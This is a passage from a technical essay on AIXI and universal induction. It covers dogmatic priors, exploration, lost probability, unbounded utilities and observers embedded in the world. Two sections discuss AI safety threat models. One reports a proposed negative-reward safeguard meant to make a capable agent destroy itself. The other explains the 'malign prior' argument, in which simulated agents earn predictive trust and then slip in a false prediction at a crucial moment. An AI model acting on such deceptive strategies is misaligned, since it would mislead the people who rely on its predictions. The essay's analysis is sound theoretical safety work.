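While the agent follows π, the two parts of ξ′ give the same probability to everything it sees, so their shares stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the agent departs from π, it can earn reward only if ν is false, so the value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ, so AIXI keeps following π whenever that value is above ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, it keeps following any policy π that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward.

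For example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π gets a third of the bits right forever, although random guessing would get half. The threat of losing future rewards has no effect if the agent cares only about the next reward.

The dogmatic machine behind this prior could pass the test for naturalness that Rathmanner and Hutter proposed, which requires a short interpreter on an agreed machine. With ε = 0.01, an interpreter for the original machine takes only about 7 bits on the new one. An interpreter for the new machine on the original mostly has to describe the original machine, π and ε, which is short if π is a simple policy such as "always go left". For prediction, a 7-bit interpreter would add at most about 7 bits of log loss over the whole sequence. AIXI has no such guarantee,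 because the prior prevents the only actions that would produce the data needed to correct it.

If the agent acts for only m steps, Leike and Hutter can even make every policy optimal. They build a machine that first reads m random bits, then flips each of the agent's first m actions where the matching bit is 1. The percepts then have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and needs redesigning if the agent's lifetime gets longer.

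### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, as are M's choices in the previous section. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal.

Suppose that some policy π̃ did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h that both can reach. Consider an environment that replays the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and reward 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than π̃, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs only a finite history and one action.

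Pareto optimality could rule out a few choices for predictions because the loss function was fixed. But the class of all computable environments includes every computable way of assigning rewards, so any behaviour is the best response to some of these environments.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

One could instead average a policy's performance over all environments. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed such an average as a definition of intelligence:

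Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν at the start and w_ν is again 2^(−K(ν)). The weights reward an agent for assuming that simple patterns will continue. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says "Yes" every time, but this questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A player too dim to see the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it is the best choice given what the player knows.

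Υ(π) is the value of π in the mixture ξ, and AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in ξ. So AIXI has the highest possible score, provided that the score and the agent use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI instead uses a suitable dogmatic prior, its score on the original machine can be as close as we like to the lowest that any policy can get. We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the reference machine used for the score, so that nearly all the weight goes to one environment. This environment gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores almost 0, and any policy with a different first action scores almost 1. For every computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its score is as close as we like to the maximum.

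*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for these weights. The results on reference machines strengthen that objection, because a preference for short programs rules out almost no ranking of policies until someone chooses the machine.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment. This optimality claim is correct and consistent with Leike and Hutter's results, because it specifies the prior. But it also holds for AIXI with a dogmatic prior that makes it do nothing, if we measure expected reward with that same prior.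 So the theorem gives an upper limit on intelligence in the ordinary sense only if the reference machine is a good one.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Against a dogmatic prior, this would help only if the data included the results of actions that the favoured policy avoids. They also say that AIXI implicitly trades off exploration and exploitation, and stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. That describes the two-step example well, but a dogmatic agent is also certain enough, without ever having explored.

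### Agents that keep exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a standard that doesn't depend on the prior. It concerns the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. The strong version requires this gap to tend to zero with probability one in every environment in the class, and the weak version requires the same of the gap's average over time. Because the gap is measured from the agent's current position, opportunities the agent has already destroyed don't count against it.

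Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version of asymptotic optimality, but Laurent Orseau showed that it doesn't. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, and that for reasonable discount functions no agent meets the strong version. The second result applies only to agents whose actions are a fixed function of the history. An agent that explores at random can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring falls to zero, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

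In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for about as long as it plans ahead, then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap tends to zero for any countable class of environments. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and acts optimally for a while each time. If the agent draws a false environment that predicts more reward, it acts on that prediction and learns that it is wrong. With the dogmatic prior for ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would be an environment other than ν, so the agent would eventually depart from π.

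This exploration can lose far more reward than it gains. Suppose there are 1,001 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.999, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The first lever is not the best in any possible environment, so Thompson sampling never pulls it and tries about 500 useless levers on average before it finds the perfect one. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.99 pulls the first lever forever and loses 0.001 per step, or 1 in the first 1,000 steps. Only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, but few people would prefer its results within any period that matters to them.

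Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and choose the actions from which they expect to learn most. One version seeks the observations that are hardest to predict, but, as Leike and Hutter note in their work on computability, random noise distracts it. A better version maximises expected information gain, which is how much it expects its probabilities for the different environments to change. For example, once the agent knows that a coin is fair, it still can't predict further tosses but learns nothing from them.

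Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, combine this idea with reward in an agent named Inq. Inq usually maximises expected reward, but sometimes takes a step of an m-step exploratory expedition, with probability proportional to the information it expects from that expedition and capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). They adjust the prior slightly so that the total information to gain is finite. The probability of exploring therefore tends to zero, and Inq learns to predict the results of any course of action, including those it doesn't take. They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its planning horizon does not keep growing.

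Simpler methods fail in such a large class. An agent that takes a random action with probability 1/t, for example, can miss an opportunity that appears only at exponentially growing intervals. Restricting the class makes the problem easier. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves the result in its title for finite and compact classes of environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents the first agent proven to get within any chosen margin of optimal in the limit without a model of its environment, provided that its prior gives some weight to the truth.

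### When mistakes are permanent

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents of this kind, assumes that an agent can get back to any situation from any other. Without that assumption, no agent can be sure of doing nearly as well as one that knew the environment from the start. For example, if one of two identical doors leads to a pit with no way out, an agent that doesn't know which may choose the wrong one and never get a second attempt. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average loss per step, compared with the best policy chosen with knowledge of the environment, tends to zero if the agent can always recover most of the reward it loses through mistakes and the discount function meets some mild conditions.

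Asymptotic optimality needs no such condition, but only because an agent in a pit counts as optimal once every action there is equally bad. Cohen and colleagues prove that trying to meet this standard leads agents into pits. They assume that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability one either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

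The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every computable course of action. Suppose the agent tried one only ten times, despite having endless opportunities. Another computable environment matches the true one until the eleventh attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so in the second it would never make the eleventh attempt. It would miss the maximum reward forever and so wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore make the eleventh attempt and, by the same argument, the twelfth and every later one. If a course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

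AIXI's failure to explore looks more sensible in this light. A person is right not to jump off a cliff to test whether they can fly, even though they may be missing something by not trying. But nothing in AIXI's definition distinguishes a well-founded belief that an action is dangerous from a groundless one that comes from a dogmatic prior. The two differ only in their weights, and an agent that avoids the action in either case never collects the data that could show whether the belief is true.

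Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that maximises expected reward most of the time but explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. The mentor must avoid disasters but doesn't have to be an expert. The guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover a good option that the mentor never tries.

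## Assigning utilities when probability is missing or stakes are unbounded

AIXI's formula multiplies the rewards in each possible future by that future's probability and adds up the results. This works if the probabilities sum to one and the total reward is bounded. But a universal mixture loses some probability after every history, and some things people care about, such as the number of lives saved, have no obvious upper limit.

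### Lost probability as death

Lost probability didn't affect the simple decisions in the sixth section, but it matters to an agent that plans, because some actions may lose more probability than others.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets lost probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions. The paper proves that AIXI values death exactly as it would a permanent state with a reward of 0, because neither adds anything to the sum of rewards.

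This makes the agent's choices depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Normally, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't affect those choices, because it raises the value of every policy equally. But death keeps its value of 0 when the other rewards change. An agent that can either earn 0.3 per step forever or die at once will choose to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living earns −0.7 per step, and the agent chooses to die. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an AI system would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

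An agent can't observe its own death, so every step it survives counts as evidence that its environment is safe. Suppose one hypothesis gives the agent a 10% chance of dying at each step, and a second predicts the same percepts without the risk. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so after 44 steps they have fallen by a factor of about 100, although only one agent in a hundred would survive that long in the risky environment. Martin and colleagues prove that the probability of death AIXI assigns to its actual course of action tends to zero, even if the true environment is risky. For actions it avoids, the probability can stay high because AIXI gets no evidence about them.

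*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that an older definition of AIXI's value counts rewards only in histories that never end. It therefore treats death more harshly than the recursive formula in the previous section, which counts every reward received. In the paper's example, one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and the other earns, say, 0.01 and then nothing forever. The agent takes the 0.01 under the older definition and the 1 under the recursive formula.

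Lost probability is a strange estimate of the chance of death. The guaranteed loss from the first section is larger after 1,000,000 steps than after most numbers of steps of similar size, and few real dangers follow this pattern. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that lost probability and the chance of death tend to coincide.

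### Lost probability as a defect or as ignorance

Lost probability could instead be a defect in the predictors. Sterkenburg describes how a mixture can pool the forecasts of many predictors without assuming that any of them is true. On this view, a program that stops printing has only stopped forecasting, so we can normalise the remaining forecasts. But Wyeth and Hutter note that there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, let alone a lower semicomputable one.

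They propose treating lost probability as ignorance about what comes next. The core of a semimeasure ν is the set of probability measures that give each set of infinite histories at least as much probability as ν does. Each measure in the core reassigns the probability that ν loses after a history x to infinite histories that begin with x. In the toy mixture with program D, the forecasts after 0000 were 34/39 for a 0 and 3/39 for a 1, with 2/39 lost. The probability of a 0 therefore ranges from 34/39 to 36/39 across the core.

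To choose between policies, we then need a rule for turning a whole set of probability measures into one value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which dates from 1954. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν assigns to infinite histories with utility at least b. For an ordinary probability measure, the formula gives the expected utility. For example, if the utility is 3 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, the integrand is 1/2 for b up to 3 and zero after that, so the integral is 1.5. For a semimeasure, the probability lost after x counts towards ν(u ≥ b) only if every infinite continuation of x has utility at least b.

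The Choquet integral is therefore the lowest expected utility that any measure in the core gives. No measure p in the core can give less, because p(u ≥ b) is at least ν(u ≥ b) for every b. One measure in the core gives exactly this value, because it assigns all the lost probability to the worst continuations. (If there is no single worst continuation, some measures come as close as we like.)

### A choice that reverses

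Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with a "perilous" environment. At each step the agent takes action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2. Action 2 also has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

The safe policy always takes action 1, so its value is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The risky policy always takes action 2, and it receives the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Its recursive value is

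2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so an agent that uses this value plays safe.

For the Choquet value of the risky policy, note that every infinite history has a utility of at least 1, because the lowest possible reward is 1. So ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 1. With probability 1/2, the agent receives at least one reward of 2, which guarantees a total of at least 3/2. With probability 1/4 it receives at least two, which guarantees 7/4, and so on. The integral adds up these steps:

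1 + (1/2)(1/2) + (1/4)(1/4) + (1/8)(1/8) + … = 4/3.

The risky policy is now better than the safe one.

| How lost probability counts | Risky policy | Safe policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older definition: rewards count only if the history never ends | 0 | 1 |
| Death: reward 0 from then on (recursive value) | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance: lowest reward from then on (Choquet value) | 4/3 | 1 |
| Defect: normalised away | 2 | 1 |

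The value 4/3 depends on which rewards count as possible. If 0 were also included, the worst continuation would earn 0 forever and the risky policy's value would drop back to 2/3, even if this environment never gave that reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet and recursive values always agree if the rewards are non-negative and include 0. Adding a reward that never occurs can therefore reverse the choice, which is an awkward feature of the Choquet rule. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

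Unlike the recursive rule, the Choquet rule ranks policies the same way wherever zero is set on the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from both rewards in the perilous environment, the Choquet values fall by 1, to 1/3 for the risky policy and 0 for the safe one, so the risky policy still ranks higher. The recursive values also become 1/3 and 0, so an agent that uses them switches from the safe policy to the risky one. When all rewards are negative, the recursive rule makes death, the end of the percepts, the best outcome. The Choquet rule treats death as the lowest reward forever, so the agent has no reason to seek it.

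### Utilities other than reward

*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) objects that AIXI would tamper with its input to see good things instead of making good things happen. It discusses agents that assign utility to whole histories of actions and observations.

Wyeth and Hutter generalise this idea with an agent that uses AIXI's mixture but maximises the expected value of a utility function u. Under the death interpretation, the probability lost after x is the probability that the history ends at x, so u must also assign utilities to finite histories. If u is the sum of the discounted rewards received so far, the expected utility is the recursive value. Under the ignorance interpretation, u only needs to cover infinite histories.

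They require u to be continuous, which means that as we fix more and more of a history, the range of utilities still possible shrinks to a single value. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t with no discounting. Pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing earns nothing. This utility function isn't continuous, because never pressing has utility 0, while a history that matches it for a million steps can have utility close to 1. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because later rewards have too little weight to change the total much.

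The Choquet value is also easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it is lower semicomputable for a lower semicomputable semimeasure if u is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable. As we run programs in parallel and find more probability for a history, we can add the utility that the history guarantees, so the estimate never falls. The best policy's value is lower semicomputable too, because we can estimate the values of all policies in parallel and keep the highest estimate so far.

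Under the death interpretation, this can fail if some rewards are negative. Newly found probability may then bring further losses, which lower the estimate.

Lower semicomputability of the value brings limited practical gain. It doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's earlier result that, for any fixed margin of error, there is a limit-computable policy whose recursive value is within that margin of the best.

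The Choquet rule also needs utilities to have a lower limit. The universal mixture loses some probability after every history, so without this limit the worst case would make the value minus infinity. Unbounded utilities cause problems even when no probability is lost.

### Stakes that grow faster than probabilities shrink

Suppose that environment number n has prior probability 2⁻ⁿ and offers a utility of 2^(2ⁿ). The products of probability and utility for the first five environments are 2, 4, 32, 4,096 and 134,217,728, and they keep growing, so the expected utility is infinite. A prior of 2^(−2ⁿ) would stop the products from growing in this example, but they would grow again with other environments that offer 2^(2^(2ⁿ)).

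In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that this problem affects every unbounded computable utility function. In the paper's simple setting, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to agents that act, under two main assumptions. First, the environment computed by program number i has a prior probability of at least ρ(i), for some positive computable function ρ. Second, a program can take any number m and find a finite string of percepts that guarantees a utility of at least m. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined.

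The proof uses a function that grows too fast to compute. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. For any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. If it weren't, we could add a constant to f and get a computable function F that is always above B. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's implies that some program prints F(m), where m is its own number. But B(m) is at least as large as anything program m prints, so B(m) ≥ F(m), which contradicts F being always above B.

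Next, we turn each program n into an environment. This environment runs program n until it prints a number N, finds a string of percepts that guarantees a utility of at least N, and shows the agent that string whatever the agent does. Let G(n) be the environment's program number, which we can compute from n. The environment's prior probability p is at least ρ(G(n)), so 1/p is at most 1/ρ(G(n)), which is computable. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, so infinitely many of these environments have a utility greater than 1/p. Each adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge.

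More data doesn't solve the problem, because we can build the environments to reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, and then updating never lowers their probabilities.

The difference in expected utility between two policies can also fail to converge. These particular environments don't affect the difference, because they treat all policies alike, but we can modify them to show the valuable percepts only if the agent takes a particular action next. AIXI avoids the problem because its total discounted reward is bounded.

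De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the problem, such as utilities that depend on something besides percepts, or utilities that no program can compute. An example of the second kind is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, which de Blanc says has a finite expected value despite being unbounded. This is true if the prior gives program number i a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, because complexity then grows only like log i. With the weights 2^(−K), however, the expected value is infinite. More than half of all k-bit strings have complexity of at least k − 1, and their total weight is at least 2^(−K(k)) up to a constant factor, so they contribute at least about k · 2^(−K(k)) to the expected value. If k is 2ʲ, this is at least about 2ʲ/j², which grows without limit.

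### Pascal's mugging

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³ = 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, but a short program can compute it.

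The story about magic powers is complex, so its prior probability is tiny. But even if that probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give practically 3↑↑↑↑3. An agent that sums probability times lives would therefore pay.

The mugging can work without infinite sums. An agent that considers only finitely many hypotheses has a finite expected utility, but the mugger's hypothesis can still determine its choice. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger insists that his powers are strictly finite.

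But the number has to be enormous. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky notes that Bostrom's mugger offers only 10¹⁸ days of happiness, and a story that takes more than 60 bits to specify has a prior probability below one in 10¹⁸, which is low enough to offset the offer. For 10¹⁰⁰ lives, about 332 bits are enough. For a googolplex of lives (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰), the story would need about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and nobody could plausibly claim that it is so complex.

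One reply is that the stranger might just as easily kill people because we paid as because we refused, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel almost perfectly. The stranger's words are at least slight evidence about what will happen, and with stakes this large, even the slightest difference in probability determines the choice.

### Can a different prior help?

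De Blanc's theorem still applies to priors that fall faster with program length, provided they fall at a computable rate. To avoid the theorem, a prior must fall below each positive computable function of the program's number for at least some environments.

A penalty on running time can do this, because no computable function of a program limits how long it runs before halting. If simulating N people takes at least N steps, dividing a program's weight by its running time offsets the number of lives. Yudkowsky called this a hack and doubted that explanations are less likely because they need more computation. Simulating lights on a painted backdrop might take less computation than simulating galaxies, but that is a poor reason to believe in the backdrop. The penalty also fails for utility functions that can grow much faster than running time. If utility is a number shown on a screen, a program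 can display a thousand-digit number in roughly a thousand steps.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed penalising claims of influence instead. If N people exist, only a few of them can each control the fate of all the others, so the chance that a given person is in that position is about 1/N. Yudkowsky combines this with the usual penalty for complexity. A hypothesis of complexity K in which we control N lives then contributes about

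2^(−K) · (1/N) · N = 2^(−K)

to the expected number of lives saved, and these contributions have a finite sum. Both penalties are necessary. With the influence penalty alone, each value of N would contribute 1, and the sum would diverge.

The weight 2^(−K)/N makes some claims almost impossible to believe. Its regret bound is K + log₂ N bits, which for a googolplex of people is about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger tears open the sky as proof, but the listener still can't believe the offer. A colleague then finds a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the data, and the listener must reject it too, because it would allow our descendants to create a googolplex of people.

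Evidence can overcome the penalty when the numbers are smaller. If the accessible universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior probability that people on Earth control its future is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around a room.

Evidence can also offset the penalty. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability rises from 1/N to about 10⁹/N, and paying five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation. The decision then depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. Yudkowsky found this suspicious, because the listener pays while almost certain that the mugger is lying, but he knew of no better prior. Hanson's argument is narrower than de Blanc's theorem, because it gives a reason to doubt that we control a vast number of people but no clear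 reason to doubt that a vast number will appear on a screen.

### Bounding utility or changing the rule

A bounded utility function guarantees that expected utilities converge, without changing any beliefs. Whether it also makes the agent refuse the mugger depends on the bound. Suppose five dollars is worth one unit and nothing is worth more than 10¹³ units. The agent then refuses unless paying raises the probability of the best outcome by at least 10⁻¹³, which is about the prior weight of a 43-bit program. A 100-bit story is too improbable to make the agent pay, but it would be probable enough if the bound were 10⁴⁰ units. It could also be probable enough on a reference machine that has a shorter program for the story.

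*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that if we bound utility, we have to give up the view that creating one more happy life has the same value however many others there will be. The paper keeps utilities unbounded and gives infinite values to sums that diverge. In the St Petersburg game, for example, a prize of 2ⁿ has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so every term adds 1 to the expected value. The paper's method gives a half chance of playing half the value of playing, whereas ordinary arithmetic gives both the same infinite value. This lets us compare such gambles, but tiny probabilities can still dominate. Any fixed chance, however small, of a large enough infinite reward has a higher value than the St Petersburg game.

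*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) replaces expected utility with stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability for some level. Few gambles dominate their alternatives when considered alone, but people who care about the total value in the world are already very uncertain about that total. Tarsney shows that enough background uncertainty makes many gambles with a higher expected value dominant, so the rule agrees with expected utility in most ordinary cases. The rule doesn't require an agent to accept a gamble whose advantage depends on a sufficiently small probability of an extreme payoff, so the agent can refuse Pascal's mugger without bounding its utilities or changing its prior.

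## Agents inside the world they predict

The predictors and agents in the earlier sections are outside the world. They receive symbols from the environment, and the agents also act on it, but the environment neither contains them nor computes their choices. Real observers are part of the world they try to predict, which causes difficulties even before they act. For example, a short program might simulate the entire physical universe, but to predict the next image from a particular camera, it must also specify where in the universe to look.

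### Locating the observer

Wei Dai proposed a way to count the cost of looking on a mailing list in the late 1990s. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains the proposal, whose name is short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". It treats each moment of an observer's experience as a string of bits, and weights that moment by the probability that the reference machine prints the string on random input. Observers should then expect to find themselves having experiences with high weights. Finney suspects that most of the weight of experiences like ours comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects an observer in it. If the first part takes W bits and the second takes L bits, the observer's weight is about

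2^(−(W + L)).

Suppose two people wake up in identical rooms with identical memories, in a universe whose program takes 400 bits. Locating the first person takes another 90 bits and locating the second takes 100. Their weights are 2⁻⁴⁹⁰ and 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The 400 bits cancel, and the 10-bit difference makes the first person's weight 1,024 times larger. Each person should therefore be 99.9% sure of being the first.

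Suppose both people can take the same bet, which wins $1 in the first room and loses $100 in the second. By these weights the bet is worth about 90 cents, so both people accept, and together they lose $99. The second person's experience is just as real as the first's, and it is hard to see why its longer description should make anyone less likely to have it.

If a universe contains infinitely many people with the same experiences, we can't give them all the same positive probability, because the sum would be infinite. Weighting them by program length solves this problem, because the weights are positive but unequal and have a finite sum. These weights may also help with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance in a very old universe, complete with false memories. Such brains could vastly outnumber ordinary people. But if there are N of them for each person, and each takes more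 than log₂ N extra bits to locate, their total weight is smaller than the person's.

### Which description is the shortest?

The proposal gives definite answers only if we know the shortest program that locates each observer. A wiki page titled *UDASSA* illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a fair coin decides whether a sleeper wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), with no memory of any earlier awakening. If all three possible awakenings have equally long programs, the sleeper should give heads a probability of 1/3 on waking. But if the programs use one bit for the coin and, after tails, a second bit for the awakening, each awakening after tails has half the weight of the one after heads, and the probability of heads is 1/2. Philosophers have defended both answers.

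Nobody has such a theory. The shortest program might locate an observer by coordinates, a nearby landmark or some property of the observer's brain, and each method favours different people. With coordinates, a person's probability weight would change as they walked around. It is also unproven that programs have separate parts for describing physics and locating the observer, since a program could save bits by reusing its description of physics as coordinates. Everyday probability estimates at least resemble the exact calculation, but a guess about the shortest program for locating an observer has no such connection to the true answer. The universal distribution may be a good prior for prediction and still offer almost no usable guidance about where one is.

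Dai later gave up the proposal for other reasons, which he set out in 2007 and reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In his example, a scientist has uploaded a player into a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of the player. The player then guesses whether the die landed on 0, and the player's family gets money if the guess is right. Over the ten equally likely rolls there are 100 copies of the player, 91 of them where the die landed on 0. If every copy counts equally, the player should be 91% confident that the die landed on 0. But the family gets money in nine cases out of ten if the player answers no, so Dai would answer no.

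A reader replied that picking out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 bits, so copying need not raise the probability of a 0 above 10%. That defends the proposal in this case, but only if the shortest program does need those bits. Dai concluded more generally that choices should depend on the weights of the outcomes a person cares about, not on the weight of the person's own experience. He suggested interpreting those weights as how much the person cares about each outcome, in which case they needn't be objective.

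### Could a program's inhabitants influence the prior?

Programs that simulate worlds also simulate whoever lives in them. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that some of these inhabitants could deliberately influence the universal distribution, and Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

A very short program can run a world with simple laws, such as Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. If it runs for long enough, intelligent agents may evolve and take control of much of that world. They may realise that some program simulates their world and prints the contents of certain cells. That program is one of the hypotheses in M, so what the agents write in those cells affects M's forecasts. They could look for people in other worlds who use M to make important decisions. If the agents predicted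 those people's data accurately for a long time, their program would gain weight, and they could then write a false prediction at a crucial moment to serve their own aims.

The agents' program would behave like B in the toy mixture, which matches A for four symbols and then diverges. B needs extra bits to describe the switch. Xu argues that a malign program need not be longer than an honest one for this reason, because the agents decide to switch themselves and the program doesn't have to specify it.

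Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a world with such agents and a procedure for reading its cells. This estimate should be compared with the length of the honest program, which can also generate the data from a short description, consisting of our physics and the location of our sensor. The size of the data is the wrong standard, although someone who uses M for an important decision might already have a million bytes of it.

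A fairer comparison accounts for the agents not knowing which data their predictions need to match. They must spread their probability over many possible worlds and sensors, which takes about W + L bits, the same as the honest program, minus whatever they save by ignoring data they don't care about. For their program to outweigh the honest one, the savings must exceed the length of the description of their own world. Xu guesses that they could ignore all but one in a thousand decisions and all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, because few universes would use a reference machine that favours them. Together these would save 30 to 40 bits, but even Xu's lowest estimate for describing the agents' world is 80 bits.

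The rest would have to come from the bits needed to locate a predictor. An honest program must single out a sensor that someone uses for predictions from among all the stars and dust clouds in the universe, while the agents consider only such sensors from the start. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* makes a similar comparison and leaves open which side needs fewer bits.

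Domination limits M's total extra log loss, so the agents can't cause errors in M's predictions very often, but a few errors at important moments might be enough for their purposes.

### What the inhabitants would need to know

M is uncomputable, so agents in a computable world can't simulate anyone who uses it. According to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, this means they can't work out what to write, even though they can influence M. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but on this view they couldn't influence its predictions, because a practical predictor would favour fast programs and give very little weight to one that has to simulate a whole world before printing anything. A commenter answers that the agents don't need an exact simulation, just as one of ten experts who advise a government can guess how to win its trust without building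 a copy of it.

Another difficulty is that the agents can't see the program's output. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is alive, another of about the same length prints a 0 instead. Defenders of the argument reply that the agents can write to several of the simplest channels at once. Only a tiny fraction of the programs that simulate their world need to print the right data, as long as that fraction is much larger than it would be by chance.

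Predicting other worlds would also take a lot of computing power that the agents could use for something else, and different groups of agents might influence M in opposite directions. Xu expects these influences to cancel less than one might think, because weights fall exponentially with program length, so the simplest world whose agents care about a given decision may outweigh all the others.

*Changing my mind* nevertheless accepts that M has a real flaw here. People who run a predictor know that it runs on a computer somewhere in their world, but M's prior doesn't include this information. Under M, it is therefore a coincidence that the data come from an inhabited planet, and a world full of agents who simulate inhabited planets would explain that coincidence. The post still guesses that M isn't malign in practice, because the other world would have to be simple, produce intelligent life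 early, have a lot of computing power and contain agents who care about influencing worlds they can never visit.

Giving the predictor the missing knowledge might not be enough. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a scenario in which aliens build real planets that resemble Earth and interfere with each one just as its people make an important decision. If these planets outnumber the original, a predictor that knows it is on an Earth-like planet should still expect interference. A penalty on running time may not remove the threat either, because a program could reason about the aliens in general terms without simulating them. Both sides of this debate rely on informal estimates, and the outcome depends on differences in program length that nobody can measure.

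### When an action is also evidence

AIXI's mixture takes the agent's actions as given, so they carry no information about the environment. But for an agent inside the world, the same facts may influence both its choice and what happens to it, in which case the choice is evidence about those facts.

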